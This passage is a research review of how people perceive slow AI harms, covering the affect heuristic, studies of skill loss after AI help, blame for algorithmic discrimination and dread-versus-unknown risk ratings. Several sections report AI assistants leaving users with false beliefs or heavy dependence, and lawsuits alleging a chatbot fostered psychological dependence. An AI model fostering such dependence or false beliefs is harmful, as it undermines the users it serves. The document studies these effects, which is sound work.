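In Weber's account, people who learn about climate change through personal experience respond with feeling and worry little, while people who learn about it through statistics reason about it and worry a lot. The card experiment seems consistent with this account, but its result can be explained without separate systems for feeling and reasoning, because someone who reasoned perfectly from seven winning cards would also choose the gamble.

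Feeling may even explain why the people who saw the pie charts were cautious. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people give small stated probabilities too much weight because the mere possibility of a bad outcome frightens them. If so, a statistic can raise concern by causing fear, without much analysis. The features that define each system also don't always occur together. An experienced accountant, for example, applies learned rules quickly and with little effort. The distinction between what people have lived through and what they have read is still useful, whether or not the brain has a separate system for each.

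Moore and colleagues call their result a "boiling frog" effect, after the apocryphal story of a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies. The story matches their findings only in part, because the frog does not notice the heat, while the Twitter users' mood still suffered. The story also depends on the water heating slowly, but Moore and colleagues estimated what happens when a county has the same unusual temperatures year after year, which could just as well follow a sudden change. Their results suggest that people can get used to an abrupt change within about five years. A slow change may never surprise them at all, but that is an inference from the moving baseline. The penny-jar experiment compared slow and sudden change directly, and its result failed to replicate.

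Some AI changes have been sudden, such as the release of a chatbot that millions of people began using within months. If people respond to technology as they do to the weather, these changes could become normal too. The comparison is imperfect because people often choose to use AI and benefit from it, whereas nobody chooses a heatwave. Counting how often readers remark on AI-written articles also would not show whether those who stopped remarking no longer care who wrote the articles or have learned to check them more carefully.

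Mood would also be a poor guide. It worked for temperature because extreme weather makes people feel worse. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues examined, users rated potentially disempowering exchanges more favourably than average, so researchers who measured mood might find contentment and miss the harm. They would need to measure the harm separately from people's awareness of it. The colonoscopy study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* measured the harm. Researchers could measure awareness by asking the same doctors whether they thought their detection of tumours had changed.

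## Experiments on benefits, perceived risk and dependence on AI

Unlike a heatwave, an AI assistant can be useful from the first day, and some psychologists think that usefulness alone can make a hazard seem safer. Whether this makes people too relaxed about AI depends on three claims: that people like AI, that liking it lowers the risk they see in it, and that using it erodes their abilities or their control over their own decisions. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for each comes from different studies.

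### One feeling for both risk and benefit

In practice, riskier activities tend to be more beneficial. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that a very useful technology may be safe or dangerous, but people would probably ban one that was dangerous and nearly useless. Yet people tend to see less benefit in activities they consider riskier. They tend to rate vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as high in benefit and low in risk, and smoking, alcohol and food additives as low in benefit and high in risk.

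*A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship* (Alhakami and Slovic, 1994) found that the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit was robust and depended on a person's overall evaluation of the activity. People who liked an activity thought it both useful and safe. Finucane and colleagues named the shortcut of judging risks and benefits from one overall feeling the "affect heuristic". It takes less effort than weighing the pros and cons.

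People might also rate beneficial things as less risky because they subtract the benefits from the risk and report what is left. Subtracting takes thought, unlike reacting from feeling, so hurrying people should strengthen the pattern only if feeling produces it. Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate 23 items, such as cars and pesticides, for risk and for benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds per item, with an on-screen countdown. The correlation between risk and benefit across participants averaged −0.37 for the hurried group and −0.12 for the others. For alcohol, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. The study was small, though, and a comparison based on each student's own ratings only just approached statistical significance.

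A second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short passage about either the risks or the benefits of each, and rated them again. A passage about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. The passage also raised the benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although it did not mention benefits.

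Many students did not react this way. Only half of the attempts to change a rating moved it in the intended direction. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated this second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The effect appeared again, except in one condition:

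| What people read | Rating the passage did not mention | Predicted change | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one across the twelve combinations of passage and technology. These correlations are based on group averages, so they overstate the link for individuals.

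The replication makes it hard to doubt that information about benefits can lower perceived risk. But Efendic and colleagues note that neither they nor the original researchers showed that feelings cause this, and that people may simply take "risky" to mean "bad". The exception was that people who learned that a technology was less useful than they had thought did not come to see it as more dangerous, so a disappointing AI product might not make its users warier.

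### When the risk comes with a daily benefit

If one paragraph about benefits can lower perceived risk by 0.6 points out of ten, hundreds of useful answers from an AI might lower it further. Nobody has shown this with these methods. Participants read about the technologies without using them and gave their second ratings soon afterwards. People might also get used to a daily benefit, as they do to unusual weather, so that it stops adding to their good feeling about the technology.

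Some of the reassurance would be reasonable. A long run of correct answers is evidence that an assistant is accurate, at least on similar questions, but not that the user could still do the work alone. The affect heuristic would mislead people if satisfaction with the answers also made them less worried about their own skills.

The benefit and the harm can also be hard to separate. A student who has an AI assistant write an essay saves effort by skipping the practice that builds the skill, whereas a factory can filter its smoke and still sell the same goods.

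### How Germans rated 71 AI scenarios

The best test of this pattern for AI itself is a survey. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 people, chosen to represent the German population, about things AI might do within ten years. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral. These are some of the averages:

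| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| destroys many jobs | 46 | 49 | −14 |
| threatens my professional future | −18 | 15 | −20 |
| controls what messages we receive | 52 | 56 | −18 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | 57 | −24 |
| makes society lazy | 27 | 38 | −22 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | 47 | 21 | 32 |
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 39 | 2 | 29 |

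Scenarios that seemed riskier also seemed less useful, with a correlation of −0.52 across the 71 statements. People who saw more benefit in AI also generally saw less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 across people. Perceived risk and benefit together accounted for about 96% of the variation in how positively people rated the scenarios. Such a close fit suggests that the questions partly measured a single attitude. The affect heuristic would produce this result, but so would hurrying through dozens of ratings in about ten minutes.

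Germans were still worried about AI. On average, they rated its risks 35 points above neutral and its benefits 5 points below. The ratings were negative partly because the statements included AI deciding about people's deaths and criminals misusing it. But even medical diagnosis, the scenario with the highest benefit rating, scored above neutral for risk. When respondents were asked to choose one priority for governing AI, 45% picked human control and supervision. The affect heuristic implies that enthusiasts will worry less than sceptics, but both groups may still worry a good deal.

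People also thought it likely that AI would destroy many jobs but unlikely that it would threaten their own professional future. More than a fifth of the sample had retired, which explains some of that gap. The survey covered one country at one time, and it cannot show whether using AI changes how risky it seems. People who fear AI may be less willing to see its benefits, which would produce the same correlation.

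### Performance after the AI is gone

Even if liking AI makes it seem safer, that is a problem only if AI does some harm that people could overlook. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for such a harm in three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans. One group solved problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group worked without AI. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning, and both groups attempted three more problems without AI.

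| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first study | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second study | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but the AI group could get the answers from the assistant. They dropped 6 of 191 people from the AI group and 43 of 163 from the control group, which left the control group with stronger participants on average.

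The second study fixed this by testing participants before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading study found a gap of 0.42 standard deviations in a much smaller sample.

Performance seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. In the second study, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People who said they had not used the AI solved 89%. Participants chose how to use it, so these results may partly reflect existing differences between people, although the groups had scored similarly on the first test.

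Lost ability probably does not explain the whole gap. The control group had just practised on eleven problems that many in the AI group had handed to the AI, so some of the gap may be learning that the AI group missed. Annoyance at losing the tool may also have reduced effort, since nobody earned more for correct answers. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the final test followed immediately, so Liu and colleagues do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or grows with daily use. They suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take seconds, which makes working without AI feel harder. This would be a shifting baseline for effort, but they did not test it.

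Other studies have found mixed results. In a trial cited by Liu and colleagues, Bastani and others found that practising mathematics with GPT-4 made high-school students perform worse later without it. A version designed as a tutor partly prevented this harm. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was lower, and those who asked did worse once the AI was removed. The researchers assigned the costs at random, but participants chose whether to ask, so the difference may partly reflect weaker solvers asking more often.

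*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which participants worked on a problem with or without an AI assistant, then answered questions about it unaided. Less educated participants did modestly better if they had used AI, and more educated participants did no worse. But because the questions were about the same problem, participants could draw on what the assistant had told them, which made the test easier than solving a new problem.

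The colonoscopy study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more realistic than the trials because it followed experienced professionals at work for months. But it was observational, so something other than AI could have lowered their detection rate. The trials show that AI help can weaken performance minutes later, and the colonoscopy study suggests that a practised skill can fade. Nobody has yet combined random assignment with months of ordinary use.

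### What users' ratings reveal about dependence

Losing a skill is different from losing control over one's decisions. Sharma and colleagues treat people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In their study, about 8% of conversations with AI about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

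Users' thumbs-up ratings of harmful conversations depend on whether they notice the harm, so the ratings are not clear evidence that people enjoy what harms them. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief rated their conversations more favourably than average, and most went on believing it. Conversations in which users had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up than average, partly because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret. The ratings also measure satisfaction with a conversation, and Sharma and colleagues did not ask anyone how risky AI seemed.

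Some evidence suggests that dependence is growing. Potentially disempowering conversations and warning signs both became more common in the user feedback, though each stayed below 10%. The warning signs include reliance on the assistant and emotional attachment to it. A shift towards personal subjects cannot explain the whole rise, because potential disempowerment also increased within the subjects where it was already most common. But users may simply have become more willing to confide in an assistant.

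The study did not follow individuals over time, so it cannot show that anyone became more dependent. Claude models rated the severity, and their ratings fell within one level of a human's rating more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

### Sensible reliance and uneasy reliance

Relying on a tool can be a sensible division of labour. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person has lost a skill without losing control over where to go. Following a doctor's advice need not be disempowering either.

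A small loss of unaided ability may be worth accepting. Suppose an assistant raises someone's score by 20 points when it is available and leaves them 6 points worse off when it is not. Their average score rises if they have it more than 23% of the time. But this calculation omits what else the skill is needed for. Liu and colleagues argue that students with calculators still need to learn fractions because algebra depends on them. People may also need a skill to recognise when the AI is wrong, in which case constant access to the assistant does not make up for the loss.

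The trade-off is also easier to defend if people know what they are giving up. Wu and colleagues found that predictions based on people's scores with AI overestimated how well they would do without it. Anyone who judged their own ability by their assisted work could make the same mistake and give up more than they intended.

Other users know they depend on AI and dislike being dependent. In one group of conversations with severe reliance, people consulted Claude before almost every action, worried about reaching their message limit, and kept returning after saying they meant to act on their own. Some users who had handed over many of their decisions said they could not think for themselves. They kept using AI despite their worries, so heavy use is poor evidence that people feel safe. These cases are extreme, and finding out how many ordinary users both rely on AI and worry about it would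 take surveys.

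## Experiments on blame when harm has no clear culprit or victim

People who enjoy using an AI assistant may overlook what it does to them. When they judge harm to others, they usually want to know who did it. Gilbert guessed that people stay calm about a threat without a culprit. Moral psychologists have a theory that would explain why, and some of their experiments vary the culprit and the victim separately.

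### A wrongdoer and a sufferer

Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) argue that people understand immoral acts through a template of two minds, a "moral dyad" of an agent who intends something and a "patient" who suffers. A burglar robbing a pensioner fits this template easily, but a hurricane injuring a pensioner does not, because a hurricane has no intentions.

Schein and Gray (2018), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, add that people condemn an act in proportion to how far it breaks a norm, how bad it makes them feel, and how much harm they see in it. They define harm narrowly, as damage that an intentional agent causes to another mind, and they think people perceive it by intuition and in degrees. A firm that buys software and stops hiring graduates intends to save money and breaks no rule, so the theory predicts mild condemnation at most, even if the graduates suffer.

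People may also complete the template when half of it is missing. According to an article in The Psychologist, they see harm even in offences that seem to have no victim. This would help the theory explain anger at flag burning, if the people who are angry think it hurts soldiers or the nation. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since anger at any victimless act can be attributed to an imagined victim. Reducing all of morality to harm may be too good to be true, according to a critique published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, since in rival theories people have several separate moral concerns.

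The theory therefore allows two opposite reactions to slow harms. People may see no wrong because they see no culprit, or they may supply one, as some do when they explain why jobs have disappeared.

### Human causes and named culprits

People seem to mind a harm more when somebody caused it. *Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Siegrist and Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments on this. People judged the same bad outcome, such as a number of dead birds, more negatively if humans had caused it than if nature had. But participants also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power after reading identical information about the risks, even though both are made by people. So feelings about the hazard itself matter too, as well as whether a person caused the harm.

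AI is man-made, so its harms should upset people more than a drought does. But a shrinking job market can still seem like a natural event to someone looking for work.

In *The Devil You Know*, Small and Loewenstein (2005) found that people punished identified wrongdoers more harshly than unidentified ones, even when the identification told them nothing meaningful about the person. Players in the experimental game could share money with their group or keep it, and those who shared could then pay to reduce the earnings of those who had not. Self-reported anger statistically accounted for the difference in punishment.

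Later studies often found the reverse. In *The Influence of Offender Identifiability in Second- and Third-Party Punishment*, Blanke and Twardawski review several in which people were more lenient towards identified offenders, including litterers and people accused of sexual harassment. They suspect the results conflict because the punishers were in different positions. Small and Loewenstein's players had lost money to the people they punished, whereas participants in the lenient studies were mostly bystanders, who may come to sympathise with an offender they know something about. This explanation fits the published results, but Blanke and Twardawski developed it after seeing them and proposed an experiment to test it.

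If they are right, naming a culprit for a creeping risk could backfire, because people who have not noticed that they are victims will judge as bystanders. All these studies also begin with a definite offender, known or unknown, but with slow harms it is often unclear whether there is one.

### Outrage at an algorithm

An algorithm is an intermediate case because it can do what a culpable person does without seeming to intend it. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues (2022) told participants about a technology company that hired almost no women. An audit had traced the problem to the first stage of screening, which systematically gave women lower ratings. All participants read the same description, except that some read that a human-resources specialist had done the screening and others that a self-learning algorithm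 had.

| Participants | People analysed | What they rated | Algorithm | Person | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 230 | Prejudiced motive, 0–100 | 54 | 72 | 0.69 |
| Americans | 770 | Outrage at the discrimination, 0–100 | 61 | 73 | 0.42 |
| Norwegian technology workers | 155 | Outrage, 1–7 | 6.2 | 6.6 | 0.34 |
| Men in the US and Canada | 225 | Company's legal liability, 0–100 | 49 | 67 | 0.61 |

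Five further experiments on race, age and sex discrimination found gaps in outrage of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest gap came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.26 means there is a 57% chance that a random person who read about the human would be more outraged than one who read about the algorithm, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

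For the comparison in the second row, the first 240 participants showed no statistically significant difference, so the researchers recruited several hundred more. Adding people until a result appears can produce false positives, but the researchers registered the extension in advance, and the final difference is much too large to be a false positive of this kind.

Bigman and colleagues think that people are less outraged by an algorithm than by a human culprit because they see less prejudice in it. They tested this by changing what participants knew about the programmers. When the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7, almost the same as for a human culprit (5.85). It averaged 5.52 when participants knew nothing about the programmers, and 4.96 when the programmers worked for a company run by women and known for equal pay. An algorithm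 can evidently provoke nearly as much outrage as a person when there is a culprit behind it, although participants may simply have been angry at a sexist company.

Describing the algorithm as humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own, led people to see more prejudice in it but did not make them more outraged. Among the Norwegians, the gap was wider for those who said they knew more about AI.

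People are less lenient toward the company that uses the algorithm. In another experiment, participants were already angrier at a company for screening applicants by algorithm (24 out of 100) than for using a human screener (11) before they heard of any discrimination. The news of discrimination added less anger when an algorithm was responsible, so the final levels were similar, at 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the human, which is not a statistically significant difference. When participants in a different experiment compared two companies side by side, however, they judged the one with the algorithm a little less harshly.

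The liability result also needs careful interpretation, because participants had to say whether the company was liable for *intentional* discrimination, and an algorithm's lack of intent is relevant to that. Bigman and colleagues do not call the outrage gap irrational.

The finding may also not hold in every setting. Bigman co-authored a conference poster with the opposite result, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022). In four studies with 1,252 people, participants attributed more sexism to an algorithm than to a human who had done the same thing. Until someone reconciles the two results, it is hard to predict whether people will judge an algorithm more or less harshly than a human in a new case.

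Even where the gap appears, it is modest, and outrage remains high, at an average of 61 out of 100. Participants had also read audit findings that women had lost out and what was to blame. People worried about AI's effects on skills or entry-level hiring have no such audit, and the experiments did not test how people react without one.

### How much a named victim adds

The third cue, an identifiable victim, has only a small average effect on helping, although charities have long assumed that a photograph of one named child raises more money than a statistic about thousands. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a random person who saw the identified victim would give more than one who did not about 53% of the time. The effect was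 reliable mainly for a single victim, or in particular conditions such as a photograph of a child in poverty.

Even that may overstate the effect. Maier and colleagues re-analysed these studies with a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, and put the average correlation at 0.002. They also repeated one of the best-known experiments and did not find the effect. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that their statistical method can pull the estimate of a real effect towards zero, so a result near zero does not prove that there is no effect.

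That objection does not apply to new experiments, but many of those have also been disappointing. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, reports that a working paper by René Bekkers and others found that the effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) looked at support for policies as well as donations and found no advantage in appeals about one victim. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) may explain why the idea has lasted. Across its five experiments, identified victims reliably evoked stronger feelings but did not increase donations.

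So publicizing a sympathetic victim of AI job loss would probably change little by itself. However, this research compares a named victim with unnamed ones whose need is clear. The weak effect of names and photographs is little evidence of how people respond when nobody can tell who the victims are, as in the colonoscopy study.

### Who closed the newspaper?

Blame can also disappear because too many people share it. This is diffusion of blame, the spreading of responsibility over so many actors that none seems culpable. Suppose that a small-town newspaper takes in $150,000 a year more than it spends, and that its income then falls for three reasons:

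| Who | What they do | Why | Yearly loss to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 readers | Cancel subscriptions costing $140 | They can get most news free | $70,000 |
| 35 local businesses | Each move $2,000 of advertising online | It brings in more customers | $70,000 |
| The developer of an AI search product | Has the product answer questions about the town in full | Users prefer an answer to a list of links | $60,000, from lost visits to the paper's website |

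The newspaper has lost $200,000, which leaves it $50,000 short, and it closes. The search product is part of the cause, but its developer designed it to answer in full, so it is not a fourth decision-maker.

One test of responsibility is whether the harm would have happened without a given group's contribution. All three groups were necessary here, because removing any one row of the table reduces the losses to $130,000 or $140,000, which the paper could have survived.

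Now suppose the paper's surplus had been $100,000. Everyone acts exactly as before, but any two of the losses are now enough to close it. Each group can truthfully say the paper would have closed whatever they did. Whether they have this excuse depends on the paper's finances, which most of them have never seen.

Individual readers have an even better excuse, because each one's $140 is less than 0.3% of the $50,000 shortfall in the first version. Covering it would have required 358 of the 500 to stay. The developer contributed least of the three, but it could have saved the paper with one decision, either to send more visitors to the website or to pay $50,000 a year for the reporting. In the second version the shortfall is $100,000, so undoing the developer's $60,000 share would not have been enough. The developer may also never have heard of the paper, since it made one design choice for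 the whole country.

People who had done nothing to cause the problem could also have stepped in. The town council might have found $50,000, though a newspaper that depends on council money may be slower to criticise the council. A national rule requiring search companies to pay for news could have helped many papers at once. The people who could have prevented the closure were therefore largely different from those responsible for it, so looking for the guilty party would be a poor way to find who could act.

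On Schein and Gray's account, the closure should cause more sadness than outrage, since nobody in the table broke a norm or meant any harm. Residents might still blame the developer, which is large, rich and far away. Bigman and colleagues leave open whether people would blame an algorithm, its programmers or the company that uses it, and their scenarios included nobody like the readers and advertisers.

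The closure has a date, and the reporters who lose their jobs are identifiable. The damage to what people know comes later, when no reporter attends the council's meetings and residents who would have read about a bad contract never learn of it.

### Lawsuits and data centres

Some AI harms have nonetheless acquired culprits and victims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbots. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), the parents of a 16-year-old in California brought a similar case over ChatGPT. Both suits contain all three cues: a death, a company and a named child. They also direct blame at the people who designed the chatbot rather than at the chatbot itself, much as the story about sexist programmers did in Bigman and colleagues' experiment.

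The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that foster psychological dependence. This allegation connects one death to the much more common reliance and attachment that Sharma and colleagues found in ordinary conversations. But a court has to decide what happened to one person. A company could respond with age checks and better handling of suicidal users, which might save lives without helping an adult who consults an assistant before every decision. Litigation over social media raises the same difficulty.

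On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. The suit names culprits but no particular victim. It relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Those warnings make it easier to see the companies as responsible agents, because they suggest that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. But a threat to humanity more readily suggests a catastrophe than a gradual loss of skills or influence. The suit also leaves out the employers, officials and users whose decisions to delegate make up most of the process that Kulveit and colleagues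 describe. A halt would slow that process too, but firms could keep replacing people with the models they already have.

Data centres give people a physical part of AI to oppose. A planning hearing has a date, the applicant is a company, and neighbours can say how the building would affect their electricity bills, water and sleep. These complaints are not about what the computers are for, so the company could resolve all of them, or build in another county, without changing AI's effects on jobs and knowledge. Some people may join a campaign against a data centre because they are worried about their work and have nowhere else to object, which would make the data centre a proxy for the diffuse harm. Interviews with protesters could show how common this is.

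Rock Hudson's death drew attention to AIDS because the disease that killed him was also killing many other people. The chatbot lawsuits are less closely connected to the slow harms of AI, and the data-centre disputes are barely connected to them. Both might even reduce concern about the slow harms, if Weber is right that worry about one risk can reduce worry about others. Researchers could test this by asking the same people how worried they are about jobs, skills and dependence on AI before and after a widely reported verdict.

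## Rating studies of dread and the unknown

Besides whether they have a culprit or a victim, harms differ in how new they are, how many people they kill at once, and how easily people can avoid them with a little care. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how people see these features by asking them to rate many hazards on the same scales. They call this the psychometric method.

### From nine scales to two dimensions

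For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, about 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. Some participants scored each item for its risk of causing death, with the least risky item fixed at 10. All participants rated each item on nine seven-point scales. The researchers averaged these ratings to give each item nine scores.

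The nine scales overlap a good deal. For instance, people tend to think that they understand and can control the risks they take voluntarily. Factor analysis uses this overlap to find the weighted combination of scales that captures as much of the difference between hazards as possible. It then finds a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible.

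Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. They again found two main factors, which correlated with the nine scales like this:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Unknown factor | Dread factor |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediate to delayed | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to unknown, for the people exposed | 0.98 | 0.03 |
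| Known to unknown, for science | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| New to old | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Kills people singly to kills many at once | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Calmly accepted to dreaded | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | −0.70 | 0.67 |

The squares of the numbers in the first column add up to 4.2, and those in the second to 3.3. Each of the nine scales contributes one unit of variation, so the unknown factor accounts for 4.2/9, or 47%, of the differences between hazards, and dread for 3.3/9, or 37%.

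The dread dimension is how catastrophic, deadly and uncontrollable a hazard seems. The unknown dimension is how new and poorly understood the hazard and how delayed its harm seem. Later studies also included a question about whether people can observe the harm, which is part of the unknown dimension.

### Nuclear power, smoking and food colouring

These are some of the average ratings from 2013. Higher numbers mean more of the feature named at the top of the column.

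| Hazard | Delayed | Unknown to those exposed | Controllable | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Fatal | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 1.8 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 77 |
| Nuclear power | 4.4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 64 |
| Smoking | 5.5 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 56 |
| Commercial aviation | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 34 |
| X-rays | 5.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 20 |
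| Food colouring | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 17 |

Nuclear power stood out even more in the 1970s, when it scored at or near the extreme on every undesirable scale, according to *Rating the Risks*. Experts' risk scores followed a technology's annual deaths, but the public's did so only loosely. Almost 40% of respondents estimated that nuclear power would cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of two million to one against it in a given year. The 3,300 figure omits later cancers, which some respondents may have counted.

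Smoking and food colouring are more useful comparisons for a creeping risk. Both cause harm slowly, and people dread neither very much, but smoking's risk score is more than three times as high as food colouring's. People think smoking is deadly and that smokers know the danger. A slow hazard can therefore seem very risky without causing much dread.

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that, in 2013, people gave higher risk scores to hazards they dreaded more and lower scores to hazards that were more unknown. The choice of hazards may partly explain the lower scores for unknown ones. The least understood items, such as food colouring and preservatives, also seemed unlikely to kill anyone, and participants were rating the risk of death. A list with more new, alarming hazards might have given the opposite result.

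### Accidents that seem to warn of worse

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Paul Slovic used the two dimensions to explain why some accidents cause alarm out of proportion to their death tolls. A train crash may kill many people and change little, because people feel they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor can cause an uproar if people take it as a warning of something worse. Slovic called this an accident's signal value, and expected it to be highest for hazards that people both dread and consider unknown. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power.

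Kasperson, Renn and colleagues built a broader theory of this kind of amplification in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). Signal value could also help explain why a single lawsuit over a chatbot gets so much attention, since people may wonder what else these systems will do.

A slow harm causes few accidents that could act as signals. A tumour missed because a doctor relied on AI looks like any other missed tumour. A jump in graduate unemployment would be more visible, but people have seen recessions before and could blame another one. With slow AI harms, the ordinary explanations for each signal may be a bigger problem than people ignoring the signals.

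### AI on the two dimensions

Researchers have rarely asked people to rate AI on the full set of scales. For *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 Italian workers in April 2025, about half of them in IT. The workers rated generative AI alongside malware, phishing, identity theft, credential theft, internet browsing and sharing information on social media. Five items measured dread: how uncontrollable, terrifying, fatal and involuntary the risk was, and how many people it affected. Four measured the unknown: how delayed and new the risk was, and how poorly workers and experts understood it.

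Of the seven hazards, only generative AI fell in the high-dread, high-unknown part of the map, which on Slovic's theory should give an AI accident high signal value. But the workers rated AI and internet browsing as the two least risky overall. Riskiness ratings rose with dread for all seven hazards, while their link with the unknown was mostly weak.

The questionnaire's wording may explain part of this. It described phishing and malware by the damage they do, but described AI as software that creates text, images and video, with ChatGPT as an example. Because the description of AI specified no harm, workers could have had fraud, mistakes or job losses in mind, or nothing in particular. The resulting position is for AI as a whole and shouldn't be read as the position of any of the three slow harms.

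Other studies separate the harms, but without the nine scales. In *Existential Risk Narratives About Artificial Intelligence Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and remained concerned about these present harms after reading warnings of catastrophe. Respondents to the German survey by Brauner and colleagues rated AI controlling what messages people receive as almost exactly as risky as AI escaping human control.

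Dread alone would predict neither result. An AI takeover would be new, uncontrollable, catastrophic and deadly, much like nuclear power in the 1970s, so it should worry people far more than a change in the job market. The results probably reflect how likely people think each harm is, which none of the nine scales measures. The Germans thought AI was more likely to destroy many jobs than to escape control.

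### A tentative placement of the slow harms

No published study appears to have rated economic displacement, epistemic degradation and loss of agency separately on all nine scales. The placement below is an inference from how these harms work, and it includes the later question of whether people can observe the harm.

| Feature | Economic displacement | Epistemic degradation | Loss of agency |
|---|---|---|---|
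| Voluntary | No, employers decide | Partly, since people choose their own tools but not what others publish | Seems so, one decision at a time |
| Delayed | Months to years | Years | Years to decades |
| Known to those exposed | Partly | Poorly | Poorly |
| Known to science | Disputed | Early evidence only | Mostly theory |
| Controllable by the individual | Barely | Partly, by checking sources | Seems so at first |
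| New | An old fear with a new cause | Partly | Mostly |
| Kills many at once | No | No | Only if it ends in collapse |
| Dreaded | Somewhat | A little | A little, unless people picture machines in charge |
| Fatal | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Observable | Layoffs are, missing vacancies are not | Barely | Barely |

All three harms would probably score high on the unknown dimension, but they would differ on dread. Displacement is involuntary and hard to control, two features associated with dread, because a worker cannot stop an employer from automating a job. Someone who lets an assistant plan the week has chosen to and could stop tomorrow. If people judge loss of agency by such examples, it will end up near food colouring, where risk scores were lowest.

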